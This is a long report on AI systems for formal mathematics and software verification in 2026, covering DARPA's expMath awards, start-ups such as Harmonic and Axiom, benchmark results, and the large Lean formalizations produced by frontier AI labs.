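Choosing the lemma takes some care, because the same statement with 1 in place of 3 is false, though it looks just as plausible. For example, 21 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4, but its prime factors, 3 and 7, both leave remainder 3.

Lean would never accept a proof of the false version, but it has no way to check whether a true lemma is a good one. The AI might propose the theorem itself as the "lemma", which implies the theorem but explains nothing, or a statement about this particular N, which would complete the proof but be useless elsewhere. DARPA wants lemmas that mathematicians can reuse, and it accepts equivalents of the one in the paper, so someone has to decide whether each proposed lemma qualifies.

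This lemma would make a poor test, because it appears in many textbooks and a model could reproduce it from its training data. DARPA therefore requires the evaluators to plan for lemmas outside that data. New models come out every few months, so the evaluators will need a steady supply of new papers.

By the end of the programme, the AI should predict and prove the right lemmas in 90% of the evaluation problems. It should also be 100 times faster than a graduate student working by hand, taking half an hour on a problem that takes the student 50 hours. The problems come from sources ranging from introductory graduate textbooks to research papers, and how hard it is to reach 90% depends heavily on the mix. The speed target sets no limit on computing costs, so a team could try to meet it by running many attempts at once.

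### The awards and an estimate of the total

UCLA Samueli Newsroom's *UCLA Team Awarded $5 Million DARPA Contract to Develop AI* (2026) dates the selection of the 13 teams to 21 March. Four of them have described their projects publicly, and three have given the size of their awards.

| Lead university | Partner | Award | Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCLA | None named | $5 million | Find lemmas and new proof strategies, and check proofs in Lean and Isabelle |
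| Maryland | MIT | $2.6 million | Train AI on how experts break problems down, including their failed attempts |
| UC Irvine | University of Southern California | $2.6 million | Measure whether AI helps mathematicians with unsolved problems |
| New York University (NYU) | Oklahoma State | Not stated | Translate between mathematicians' papers and Lean, and help them break problems down |

The Maryland figure comes from Maryland Today's *UMD to Lead DARPA-Funded Effort to Accelerate Mathematical Discovery With AI*, and the Irvine figure from UC Irvine's *DARPA grant for AI to drive math breakthroughs* (2026). HigherGov's *HR001126CE054* (2026) lists UCLA's contract at exactly $5,046,736 and reports 43 bids. If those bids cover the whole competition, about three in ten applicants succeeded, compared with one in ten in the AI for Math Fund's first round.

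DARPA declined to tell applicants expMath's budget, and the defence budget doesn't show it either. HigherGov's *Defense Research Sciences* lists expMath beside PROVERS under mathematics and computer science, without a separate sum. For 2026 the Pentagon moved this research to a new budget line worth $360.5 million, which includes "AI-driven mathematics", according to HigherGov's *Emerging Opportunities*. That line also covers microelectronics and battlefield medicine, among other subjects.

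The public awards allow a rough estimate of the total for 13 teams:

- If every team received $2.6 million: 13 × $2.6 million, or about $34 million.
- If every team received $5 million: 13 × $5 million, or $65 million.

Spread over three years, this comes to $11–22 million a year, or 3–6% of the new budget line. The estimate assumes the ten undisclosed awards fall within the same range. It excludes DARPA's own costs and MATHBAC, a separate mathematics programme for which DARPA planned first-phase awards of up to $2 million each.

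The programme's kickoff almost certainly took place in March 2026, although the programme page, DARPA's *expMath*, dates it to March 2025. DARPA did not publish the call for proposals until 30 April 2025, and at the kickoff, companies including Axiom explained how their technology could help expMath's "performers", the teams that DARPA chose in March 2026. DARPA had told applicants to budget for 36 months from January 2026, but UCLA's contract runs from 18 March 2026 to 18 March 2029.

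### Assumptions that lasted about a year

When DARPA designed expMath, it wrote that AI for mathematics was aimed at the International Math Olympiad, a competition for school pupils, rather than professional research, citing papers from 2022 and 2023. The notice reproduced in HigherGov's *Exponentiating Mathematics (expMath)* (2025) adds that autoformalization performed poorly and could not yet handle graduate textbook problems. The Star's *Can AI quicken the pace of math discovery?* (2025) similarly reported in June 2025 that AI models sometimes had trouble with basic problems.

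By June 2026, three months after the awards, another AI system could do much of what DARPA had asked for. *Beyond the Library* (2026) presents Theo, a group of AI agents that splits a theorem into lemmas, proves the theorem from them, and then does the same for each lemma. Theo formalized the main theorems of seven research papers. It could assume results from earlier work if it labelled them clearly, much as a journal reviewer would take earlier results as given.

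*An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026), a Lean version of one of the best-known proofs of this century, appeared in October. A month later Claude finished Kevin Buzzard's project to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, DARPA's example of a proof that was hard to get right. Claude took eleven days, according to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), the text of a lecture. According to NYU Tandon's *NYU to Participate in Federal Effort to Build AI Collaborator for Mathematics*, published that spring, an expert needed between a day and several weeks to formalize a single page.

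DARPA had also named three areas for the tests to cover: number theory, with the Riemann hypothesis as its example; computational complexity, with P versus NP; and partial differential equations, with the Navier–Stokes equations. AIAIAI.FYI's *Math* reports that the mathematician Levent Alpöge of Anthropic has since proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude and published a Lean proof. DARPA never asked its teams to solve these problems, so the tests can go ahead in number theory as planned. But the "wide gap" that DARPA saw between AI and research mathematics has largely closed, though not because of expMath.

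The teams have adapted by using commercial models. NYU's main tool so far runs on GPT-5.5. *Typical Bohnenblust–Hille Ratios* (2026), a mathematics paper written partly under the programme, used GPT-5.6 Sol to test ideas and refine estimates. This is sensible and DARPA allows it, but much of any improvement in the teams' results will come from companies that DARPA isn't paying.

### What the programme can still add

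Independent evaluation still looks worth funding, despite the many existing benchmarks. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), hosted by Google DeepMind, includes unsolved problems, and *AutoformBench* (2026) requires an AI agent to build any theory that Mathlib lacks. But both start from statements already written in Lean. DARPA tests whether an AI can think of the right statement, and compares the AI's speed with that of people.

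Jesse Wolfson, who leads UC Irvine's project, argues that problems with known answers cannot show whether AI speeds up research. He wants to measure whether it "helps a working mathematician make progress" on an unsolved problem, which avoids the risk that a model is reproducing memorised lemmas. But such progress is much harder to measure, because nobody knows how long an unsolved problem would have taken without AI, and three years is enough for only a limited number of cases.

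Irvine's work fits poorly with DARPA's original plan. DARPA's *Exponentiating Mathematics (expMath) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) told applicants that the evaluations would focus on fully automated systems and that DARPA was "not studying collaborative dynamics". DARPA wanted human subjects only to confirm that AI was faster. It nevertheless funded Irvine's study and an NYU project with "human-centered framework" in its title. Both now look like better uses of the money than another automatic prover.

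The NYU team has released Lea, an open-source tool for mathematicians who want to direct a formalization themselves. They can change the plan or edit the proof while the AI is working, whereas other systems mostly accept such corrections only between runs. *Lea* (Patel, Arturi and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which 81.7% of students and researchers preferred full or partial human control over formalization.

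Patel and colleagues tested Lea on a theorem about partitions, the ways of writing a number as a sum of positive whole numbers. The number 4 has five partitions: 4, 3 + 1, 2 + 2, 2 + 1 + 1 and 1 + 1 + 1 + 1. When a partition is drawn as rows of dots, one row for each part, its Durfee square is the largest square of dots that fits in the top left corner. This square is two by two for 2 + 2 and a single dot for the other four. The theorem counts the partitions of every number by grouping them by the size of their Durfee square, which for 4 gives 4 + 1 = 5.

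A mathematician explained the argument to Lea in a few informal messages. Mathlib had no definition of these diagrams or squares, so Lea had to write its own. It completed the proof with 38 calls to subordinate agents and 28 human messages, most of which only approved a definition or an approach. One agent needed correction because it had proved a trivial restatement of an earlier lemma instead of its target. The kernel could not have caught this error, and a lemma-removal test has to guard against the same weakness.

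Lea also tries to separate checking a proof from checking what the theorem means. A theorem counts as "verified" when its proof passes the automatic checks, but only a person can mark it "audited", after confirming that the Lean statement matches the paper's intended meaning. The mark disappears if the statement or anything it depends on changes. The evidence for Lea is still thin, since its developers ran a single case study and did not compare it with other tools.

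The programme's requirement to translate Lean proofs back into ordinary language could also help people understand what AI has proved. Claude's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to about 14 million lines, roughly nine times the length of Mathlib, so nobody is going to read all of it. DARPA anticipated this difficulty, writing that "improved understanding, not mere technical correctness" drives mathematics forward. In October, 32 mathematicians met at Harvard to discuss how their profession should adapt. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends crediting people who turn verified AI proofs into readable mathematics. DARPA's requirement for ordinary-language translations may therefore turn out to be more useful than the translation into Lean.

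The Maryland team wants to record failed approaches and how experts choose what to try next. Published papers rarely include failed approaches, so the project could produce data that AI companies cannot easily find online. It is unclear whether such records would still improve the best models.

DARPA has time to move money towards this kind of work. In the first months of UCLA's contract, it had committed only $443,000 of the $5 million. But it has no planned point at which to drop teams, so it would have to renegotiate projects one at a time. ARIA, by contrast, could cancel its grant before choosing a winner.

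### Does better mathematics lead to better software?

Through this programme, DARPA funds only pure mathematics. When applicants asked whether it would consider applications such as software verification, either in judging proposals or in evaluating the resulting techniques, it answered "No". Yet when discussing national security in its call for proposals, DARPA wrote that AI able to "provably enforce consistency with natural language documentation" would help software meet its requirements. Maryland Today also mentions algorithms that verify software for aircraft and hospitals. Both uses depend on some of the mathematics carrying over to software.

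There are good reasons to expect it to. Proofs about programs need lemmas too. For example, the proof that insertion sort works relies on a lemma that inserting a number into an ordered list leaves the list ordered. If evaluators deleted that lemma, an AI would face the same task as with the missing lemma about primes. Both kinds of proof can also use the same proof assistants, Lean and Isabelle.

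Tools may carry over to software verification even more easily than proof-finding ability. Part of Lea works inside Overleaf, an online editor for mathematical papers. If an author changes a definition, the tool rebuilds the results that depend on it and reports which ones no longer hold. A version for programs could help with the proof repairs that made seL4 so laborious to change.

The programme's work carries over less well to the parts of software verification that most need help. A mathematician usually starts with a theorem that colleagues have already discussed and stated fairly precisely. An engineer may start with a sentence such as "the aircraft must stay inside the geofence", then have to work out what it means for every combination of speed, wind and sensor failure. Better translation of mathematical papers won't supply that information. The lemmas also differ, because DARPA wants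 general ones that mathematicians can reuse across problems, while a microkernel's proof depends on many facts about its own data structures.

General-purpose models also weaken the case for funding expMath as an indirect way to improve software. Claude's verified compression library suggests that general ability carries over to programs, but AI companies are already paying to develop that ability.

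Attackers may also benefit from faster mathematics. DARPA hopes it will solve problems including the factoring of semiprimes, which are products of two primes. RSA, a widely used form of encryption, is secure only as long as this factoring is slow. AIAIAI.FYI reports that Anthropic's unreleased models have already found theoretical flaws in post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand quantum computers. Defenders gain if they hear about such flaws first, but formal verification offers little protection against them, because a proof that a cryptographic library correctly implements an algorithm doesn't help once someone has broken the algorithm.

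DARPA could find out how much carries over to software verification by adding some software to its tests. It could use VeriSoft-Bench, a benchmark of software-verification tasks in Lean cited in *LeanFlow* (Milikić, Guilloud and colleagues, 2026). The evaluators could also delete lemmas from software proofs, as they do from papers. They would need newer material than the seL4 proof, which has probably been in models' training data for years. ARIA's cybersecurity teams could supply it, because they have to publish all their specifications and proofs.

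## Venture-funded theorem-proving companies

DARPA expects better AI for pure mathematics to improve software too, but expMath won't test whether it does. Investors who share this expectation have committed far more money, investing $559 million in Harmonic and Axiom by March 2026. Both companies became known for their performance in mathematics competitions and then turned to proofs about code.

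| Company | Round | Date | Raised | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonic | Earlier funding | Before July 2025 | $75 million | Not stated |
| Harmonic | Series B | July 2025 | $100 million | Nearly $900 million |
| Harmonic | Series C | November 2025 | $120 million | $1.45 billion |
| Axiom | Seed | October 2025 | $64 million | Not stated |
| Axiom | Series A | March 2026 | $200 million | $1.6 billion |

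The Series B figures come from Chowdhry (2025), in *Harmonic*, and the Series C figures from Harmonic's *Announcing Our Series C Funding As We Build Momentum Towards Mathematical Superintelligence*. By the Series C, Harmonic had raised a total of $295 million, including $75 million before the Series B. Its valuation rose by about 60% in four months, although it had no revenue yet. The chipmaker Nvidia joined the Series C in January 2026, and Axios' *Nvidia investing in math AI startup Harmonic* (2026) reports that Harmonic was already citing coding and chip design as uses for its technology.

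### How Aristotle searches for a proof

Harmonic's system, Aristotle, treats proving a theorem rather like playing a game in which each move is a piece of Lean code. The company's technical report, *Aristotle* (2025), explains the method, and a very simple theorem can illustrate it: n² + n is even for every whole number n. One possible move splits the problem into even and odd n, which leaves two goals:

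- For n = 2k, show that 4k² + 2k is even. It equals 2(2k² + k).
- For n = 2k + 1, show that 4k² + 6k + 2 is even. It equals 2(2k² + 3k + 1).

This move works only if Aristotle proves both goals, but the theorem needs only one move that works. Aristotle therefore picks the most promising move and starts with the hardest goal it leaves, because proving the easier goals is useless if that one can't be proved. A language model suggests the moves and estimates which goals are provable. If two routes lead to the same goal, Aristotle merges them to avoid repeating work.

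Aristotle also tries to prove the opposite of each goal. If a move required n² + n to be divisible by 4, the case n = 1 would refute it and the search could abandon that move. This check also catches some badly written statements. Aristotle found four exercises in a textbook by the mathematician Terence Tao that were false as written. The check would not catch a specification that is too weak rather than false, such as the sorting specification that an empty list satisfies.

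For harder theorems, the search needs a plan:

1. The model writes a proof in ordinary language.
2. It reorganizes the proof into lemmas that each have a short proof.
3. It translates the lemmas into Lean and corrects any that Lean reports as malformed.
4. The search tries to prove the lemmas, then uses the ones it has proved to attempt the theorem.
5. If the theorem is still unproved, the model keeps the proved lemmas, adds new ones and starts again from the third step.

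The plan doesn't have to be correct, because Lean checks every step of the final proof. To train the model, Harmonic ran the search on a large collection of statements, most of which an AI had translated into Lean, and had the model imitate the moves in the proofs that Lean accepted. The model learned to judge goals by training on ones it had proved and similar ones it had disproved or failed to prove. On very hard problems, Aristotle also retrains on its failed attempts before trying again.

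At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, Harmonic's Aristotle solved five of the six problems, enough for a gold medal. Harmonic's staff translated the problem statements into Lean by hand, so the result tested Aristotle's ability to find proofs, not to formalize questions. A separate program handled geometry. One of Aristotle's informal proofs confused a sequence that decreases at some point with one that keeps decreasing. A human grader might have missed this error, but it disappeared when the system had to write the argument in Lean.

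ByteDance also reached this standard with formal proofs, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached it with ordinary-language solutions that people graded. OpenAI used a general-purpose model. General models had therefore matched Aristotle at mathematics, but not yet at formal verification, four months before investors valued Harmonic at $1.45 billion.

### Aristotle as a product

Mathematicians have used Aristotle on new problems. In *Positivity and negativity for h-bases for n* (2026), a paper on additive number theory, two of the authors used it to find the first proofs of some results and check them in Lean. The mathematician M. B. Nathanson then studied these proofs, asked Aristotle to clarify the reasoning, and worked out new proofs for the published paper. One of the two who ran Aristotle works for Harmonic, so the paper is not fully independent evidence of the tool's usefulness.

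On 27 October 2026 Harmonic began selling formal checks of software written in C and hardware designs written in Verilog. It charges by usage but has not disclosed its prices. According to EconoTimes' *Harmonic Adds Formal Checks for C Software and Verilog Hardware* (2026), Harmonic's Aristotle reads the code, suggests properties worth proving, and reports which ones it proved, which it could not, and what each result assumes.

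The first published trial took place at DIII-D, a fusion research facility in San Diego. Researchers from General Atomics ran Aristotle on Verilog code already in use in one of the facility's instruments, and it found several rare errors that might have taken days to find by hand. In a second exercise, they gave it a research paper and a 254-word prompt. In four hours, Aristotle wrote a C program for a calculation in the paper, wrote a Verilog version to run faster on a special chip, and proved that the two always give exactly the same output.

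The errors are the more persuasive result, because they were in circuits in real use and the designers had missed them. The proof in the second exercise only compares two programs that the same AI wrote from the same paper. If Aristotle had misread a formula, both programs could contain the same mistake and the proof would still be valid, so someone still has to compare the C program with the paper.

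Suggested properties have a similar weakness, because a tool that reads only the code can determine what a program does but not what it is meant to do. If a sorting function wrongly deleted duplicates, for example, "the output never contains the same number twice" would be a natural property to suggest, and Aristotle could prove it. An engineer who approved that property without much thought would have formally verified the bug as correct behavior.

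### Axiom and 43 million lines of Lean

Carina Hong left a doctorate at Stanford to found Axiom (formally Axiom Quant). Its system, AxiomProver, is a group of AI agents that take a problem in ordinary language, translate it into Lean and look for a proof. In December 2025 Axiom ran it on the Putnam, a very difficult mathematics competition for North American undergraduates. Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025* reports that the system had solved eight of the 12 problems when the competition ended and solved the other four over the following days. Its proof for the first problem took 110 minutes to produce and is 652 lines long.

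By the time Axiom raised its $200 million, its result was being presented as a perfect score. SiliconANGLE's *Verifiable AI startup Axiom raises $200M to prove AI-generated code is safe* (2026) repeats a comparison by two partners at Menlo Ventures, which led the round, that only five people have had a perfect score in the past century. Those people had six hours, so the eight problems Axiom solved in the time allowed, a strong result, are a fairer comparison.

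By May 2026, five journals had accepted papers based on AxiomProver's proofs, according to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals*. People wrote the papers and published the Lean proofs alongside them. Ken Ono, Axiom's founding mathematician, said that in some cases AxiomProver was given an open problem and completed a proof on its own in about a day.

Axiom Math's largest project so far is formalizing the classification of finite simple groups. A group is a collection of symmetries, such as the 24 ways to rotate a cube so that it looks unchanged, and finite simple groups are the pieces from which all finite groups are built. The classification lists them all. About 100 mathematicians proved the list complete over several decades, in roughly 15,000 pages. The company's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how its staff directed dozens of AI agents that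 formalized the whole proof in 24 days.

*The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, describes a formal proof 43.1 million lines long, about 27 times the length of Mathlib. AI agents produced it in 24 days, at about 1.8 million lines a day. It has nearly 2,900 lines for each page of the original proof. Most of the errors the agents exposed in the published work were minor, but 34 needed more attention. The most serious was in the argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem, where the team had to take a different route to the classification. The paper credits 31 people, so the project also took a good deal of skilled human labour.

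People who rely on the theorem still have to check its statement and definitions, including the definitions of the 26 groups that fit no general pattern. The largest of these groups has about 8 × 10⁵³ elements.

A week later Axiom released a Lean version of the Stacks Project, a 7,500-page online reference on algebraic geometry. Axiom Math's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* says the Lean version is 16 million lines long and calls it the largest reusable library of formal mathematics ever built. Other people can import its definitions and theorems into their own proofs. Axiom also runs a free online service for checking and editing Lean proofs, described in *AXLE* (Xin, Schneidman and colleagues, 2026). The service had handled more than 500 million requests by June 2026.

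Although none of this is about software, Axiom's investors say that is what they are paying for. The Menlo partners argue that language models can only produce code that looks right, and that better models won't solve this because the flaw is "architectural". They say Axiom removes the risk by having its models write proofs in Lean.

The first part of the argument is sound, since no amount of training turns a model's output into a guarantee, but this applies to Axiom's models too. The guarantee comes from Lean's kernel, which is free and will accept a correct proof from any model or person. SiliconANGLE goes further and writes that Axiom can provide mathematical certainty that a function "will always return the correct answer", but it can do that only when someone has correctly specified what the function should return.

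Axiom, like DARPA, faces the open question of whether skill at mathematics carries over to code. *Axiom Math and the Founders Who Work at the Frontier*, a post by Madrona, one of the company's first investors, says AxiomProver has shown on code-verification benchmarks that it does. The claim is plausible, given how well general models have done on verified software, but it is much weaker evidence than Axiom has offered for its mathematics, where anyone can download and check the proofs.

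### Math, Inc. and the sphere-packing proofs

Math, Inc., whose system Gauss specializes in autoformalization, is best known for finishing a proof that other people had started. Its *Completing the Formal Proof of Higher-Dimensional Sphere Packing* (2026) thanks DARPA's expMath programme, which is the clearest evidence of how the company funds its work. Gauss finished the first of the sphere-packing proofs in February 2026, a month before the university contracts described above began, so DARPA's support probably came under a separate agreement. Math, Inc. is the only company in this section that public money has clearly helped.

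Sphere packing asks how much of a space equal balls can fill without overlapping. In eight dimensions the best arrangement places the balls' centres on a grid called the E8 lattice. The lattice has one point per unit of volume, and its nearest points are √2 apart, so balls of radius √2/2 just touch. The share of space they fill is therefore the volume of a single ball:

- Volume of an eight-dimensional ball of radius r: π⁴r⁸ ÷ 24
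- For r = √2/2, r⁸ = 1/16, so the volume is π⁴ ÷ 384, or about 25.4%

The hard part is proving that no other arrangement fills a larger share of space. In 2003 Cohn and Elkies showed that any function with certain properties gives an upper limit on that share. In 2016 Maryna Viazovska found one whose limit is exactly π⁴ ÷ 384, which settled the question and later won her a Fields Medal. Her function plays the same role as the certificates in ARIA's plan, though checking it takes a lot of difficult analysis.

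Viazovska and Sidharth Hariharan began to formalize the proof in March 2024, according to *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8* (Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues, 2026). They and several other mathematicians wrote a blueprint, a detailed plan that breaks the proof into small steps, and gradually translated it into Lean. AI companies became involved in 2025. According to the team's history on the Lean community website, some members started to use Aristotle. Math, Inc. then told the team that Gauss had filled 30 of the gaps in their proof, including an integral that had held people up for months.

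Math, Inc. contributed some of these results, and then the team stopped hearing from the company. More than two months later, the team learned why: Gauss had completed the eight-dimensional proof. It did so in five days in February 2026, and the much larger proof for 24 dimensions took another two weeks, according to EPFL's *Prof. Viazovska's proofs of sphere packing formalized with AI*.

How much of this was human work depends on what one counts. OwnYourAI, a vendor that summarized the team's paper, says the code grew from 20,000 lines to 80,000 while Gauss finished the proof. By that measure, people wrote about a quarter of the eight-dimensional proof over nearly two years, and Gauss wrote the rest in five days. But Gauss started with the blueprint, the definitions and a set of working lemmas. Starting from Viazovska's paper alone would have taken longer in February 2026, though perhaps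 not much longer by the end of the year.

Line counts also overstate what Gauss has achieved. The 24-dimensional formalization reached 500,000 lines before Math, Inc. used Gauss to clean it up, which cut it to about 200,000. OwnYourAI reports that the code's quality and reusability remain problems. Mathlib's reviewers would have to deal with both before accepting any of it.

The two months of silence show how a company's interests can differ from a community's. Volunteers benefit from seeing partial results early because they can stop working on steps that someone has already proved. A start-up gets more attention, and probably more money, from announcing a finished theorem. Math, Inc. has said it will keep working with the project's maintainers so that the code stays usable. If it does, the mathematicians will have gained a lot, even if they would have liked to know sooner.

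### Sequent and other small companies

Most of the smaller companies have also built provers for mathematics. Logical Intelligence has Aleph, and Axiomatic AI has Ax-Prover, a group of agents for proofs in mathematics and quantum physics (Del Tredici, McCarran and colleagues, 2025, *Ax-Prover*).

| Company | Funding | What it is building |
|---|---|---|
| Pramaana Labs | $27 million | AI for formal verification |
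| Sequent | $2.2 million | Proofs that software obeys safety rules stated in plain language |
| Logical Intelligence | Not stated | Aleph, an automatic prover for Lean |
| Axiomatic AI | Not stated | Ax-Prover, for mathematics and physics |

Sequent, a London start-up that raised funding in November 2026, grew out of a compiler bug. Its chief executive, Charles Cooper, leads the development of Vyper, a programming language for contracts that run on the Ethereum blockchain. In 2021 he accidentally introduced a flaw into Vyper's compiler, and in July 2023 attackers used it to take more than $60 million from the exchange Curve and other projects. This account comes from Dina (2026), *Anthropic’s Series A lead investor, Jaan Tallinn, backs Sequent to mathematically prove code safe*.

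Because the flaw was in the compiler, a proof about Curve's source code would not have stopped the theft. Ramana Kumar, who had helped create a compiler with a proof of correctness, offered to do the same for Vyper, and the two founded Sequent. (He is presumably the Ramana Kumar whose "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture exposed a bug in Lean's kernel.) Their product, Alan, uses AI to look for proofs and the proof assistant HOL4 to check them.

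Curve is Sequent's first paying customer. Alan has proved that, in one type of Curve pool, where depositors leave money for others to trade with, no sequence of actions lets a user take more than a set amount from depositors. Such a proof can work like the one for sorting. If the rule holds at the start and no single action can break it, it holds after any number of actions.

Writing the rule in plain language makes the tool easier to use, but the rule can still be wrong. One of Sequent's example rules is that no user can withdraw more than their balance. An attacker who found a way to inflate their balance could empty the exchange without breaking that rule. The limit Alan proved for Curve is better because it concerns what depositors can lose.

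### Do specialized provers stay ahead?

All these companies depend to some degree on being better at proofs than a general model that anyone can rent, and in the first half of 2026 they could show that they were. In January, Aleph had solved 668 of the 672 problems in a collection from past Putnam competitions, at an average of $68 each (Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* (2026)). In May it proved 14 of 41 theorems from recent research papers, twice as many as GPT-5.5 or Aristotle, according to the company's later page, *Aleph Prover* (2026).

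By late October this lead had disappeared on at least one respected test, Vals AI's *ProofBench* (2026). It consists of 100 private problems from advanced university courses, and experts wrote the Lean statements.

| System | Type | Problems proved | Average cost per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | General | 100 | $0.56 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | General | 100 | $0.96 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | General | 100 | $2.70 |
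| Aleph | Specialized | 100 | $9.35 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | General | 99 | $0.23 |
| Aristotle | Specialized | 86 | Not recorded |

The conditions differed and, if anything, favoured the specialized systems. Aleph and Aristotle could write separate lemmas, while the general models had to fit theirs inside a single proof. Vals AI could not turn off Aristotle's web search, which Aristotle used on 60 of the problems. Aleph reached 100 only on a second run with a larger budget, when it spent $113 on the problem it had missed. The three Claude models got perfect scores without any of this help. Aristotle had earlier proved the problem Aleph missed, at a time when no general model could, so the Claude models must since have caught up.

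The companies can reply that a test on which four systems score 100% is too easy to rank them. LeanEval, the public leaderboard where AI systems proved the *Annals* theorems, is much harder. An earlier version of Lean's leaderboard shows ByteDance's prover in first place around June, with 45 problems solved. By November AxiomProver was first with 264 (Lean). Its proofs include one of the three-dimensional Kakeya conjecture, which mathematicians settled only in 2025.

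This is a real lead, but it isn't clear what it is a lead in. A team called Humanfia has proved many of the same theorems with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Humanfia wrote a program that splits a theorem into parts, assigns each part to an AI agent and checks the results. It did not train a model. (Aristotle's position says little either way. Lean's introduction to the leaderboard explains that the organizers usually drop a problem if a single request to Aristotle solves it.)

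The companies' advantage seems to have moved from the model to the system around it, which means organizing many agents, keeping millions of lines of code consistent and paying for the computing. Axiom is evidently very good at this, but such systems are easier to copy than a model that took years to train, and Claude's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem shows that a frontier laboratory can run projects of a similar size. When Axios asked about OpenAI's latest result, Ono called Axiom's work "complementary, but different", because it pairs readable papers with Lean proofs. That difference is in how the work is published, and a general model can also write Lean proofs.

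If a rented model can prove a difficult theorem for 56 cents, few customers will pay much for the proof itself. I expect the companies to earn more from connecting the tools to a customer's code, helping to choose what to prove, and keeping the proofs valid as the code changes. Harmonic's and Sequent's products already look like this.

### What investors pay for and what they leave out

Investors have funded the search for proofs, as seemed likely at the outset. The companies they back have also contributed to libraries, which, like specifications, had seemed likely to be left to others. Axiom has released the Stacks Project and runs its checking service for free. Harmonic has released its fast geometry solver as open source, in addition to its gift to the Lean FRO.

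Axiom has commercial reasons for this generosity. A library of algebraic geometry makes its own prover more capable, and every proof that Lean accepts can become training data. Famous theorems also attract customers and staff. These incentives may end while the libraries still need maintenance. Changes to Lean can break old proofs, and somebody will have to fix the broken ones across 16 million lines each time. Axiom will probably do so while the library is useful to it, but it has no duty to continue. Volunteers could hardly take over a library ten times the size of Mathlib without a lot of help from AI.

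Specifications divide more sharply into those private money is likely to fund and those it isn't, depending on who loses money when the software fails. Curve pays for proofs because a theft would ruin its business. Chip designers pay because a mistake in a finished chip is very expensive to fix. Banks have similar reasons. For these customers, private money may well bring the defence date forward without help from governments or donors.

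It works less well when most of the harm falls on other people. Suppose verifying the control software of a power station costs $2 million and lowers the chance of a major blackout by one percentage point. The blackout would cost the public $1 billion, of which the station's owner would have to pay $100 million.

- Expected benefit to everyone: 1% × $1 billion = $10 million
- Expected benefit to the owner: 1% × $100 million = $1 million

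The proof is worth five times its cost, but the owner would lose $1 million by buying it. A company such as Harmonic could make it worth buying by cutting the price to under $1 million. The prospect of cheaper proofs is the best reason to think that venture funding will help public safety. A law that made the owner pay for more of the damage would also give the owner enough reason to buy the proof.

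Even if proofs become cheaper, however, someone still has to fund the specification. Engineers, regulators and the public would have to agree on what the station must never do, which takes more discussion than computing. Once the specification was published, other stations and rival verification companies could use it for free, so no investor could expect to profit from writing it. A company could keep it secret, but then outsiders could not tell whether it was any good. ARIA requires its teams to publish their specifications, which fills a gap that I don't think investors will fill.

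The sums suggest that most investors were not aiming at public safety. Sequent, which sells the kind of protection that hopes for verified software depend on, raised $2.2 million, while Axiom raised about 90 times as much in one round. Even the investment in Sequent may not have been purely commercial, since one of the two firms that led its round belongs to Jaan Tallinn, who has long supported work on the risks of AI. Axiom's valuation of $1.6 billion makes sense only if it can reach a market far larger than today's market for formal verification. Harmonic's report states this kind of larger aim, describing mathematics as a way to unlock "a much broader set of reasoning abilities".

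That makes it hard to count the $559 million as money for defence. Better general reasoning also helps attackers, and even the verification products can be used for attack. Harmonic's chief executive, Tudor Achim, calls mathematical verification "a new way to identify defects and vulnerabilities". If Aristotle finds an input that breaks a program while attempting to prove it safe, the owner can fix the flaw. But much of the world's C code is public, so an attacker could run the same check first and find a way in.

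## What the frontier laboratories achieved without earmarked funding

Harmonic and Axiom raised $559 million to build AI that proves theorems, but the two most famous Lean proofs of 2026 came from Anthropic, which makes general-purpose models. Its Claude models formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days and, with a mathematician guiding them, proved the Riemann hypothesis. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also produced important formal proofs. None of the three relied on earmarked funding to develop its models, so these results are a good measure of how much verification capability improves as a by-product of general AI development. But all three used free tools that others had built.

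### Learning from answers that a computer can check

Language models get better at proofs partly through reinforcement learning, a kind of training that makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. With Lean, the reward can be 1 if the kernel accepts a proof and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a model attempts a theorem eight times and succeeds once. The average reward is 1/8, and a common method compares each attempt with that average:

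- The accepted proof scores 1 − 1/8 = +7/8.
- Each of the seven rejected proofs scores 0 − 1/8 = −1/8.

Training then makes the steps in the accepted proof more likely and the steps in the others slightly less likely. If all eight attempts fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing. Training therefore requires a steady supply of problems that the model can solve some of the time.

The kernel is just as useful after training. A model with a 1% chance of proving a theorem on each independent attempt has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 300 attempts (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰), and the kernel identifies the valid proof.

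The same training works with mathematics questions with known answers and with programs that must pass tests. AI companies have strong commercial reasons to train models on both, and the resulting skills seem to carry over to Lean. Google DeepMind trained AlphaProof directly on Lean proofs. Lean FRO dates AlphaProof's silver-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad to July 2024.

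### From olympiad problems to open conjectures

Two years later, the laboratories were proving results that had defeated professional mathematicians for decades.

| Date | System | What it proved | Human help | Checked in Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | AlphaProof | Olympiad problems | People translated the problems into Lean | Yes |
| May 2026 | AlphaProof Nexus | Nine open problems posed by Paul Erdős | None during the proofs | Yes |
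| August 2026 | Claude | A new result about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function | Staff examined the result and helped with the Lean version | Yes |
| October 2026 | OpenAI's model | The Unique Games Conjecture | Probably little: most results in the same release came from a single prompt | Yes |
| October 2026 | OpenAI's internal system | The Exponential Time Hypothesis is false | Not stated | Yes |

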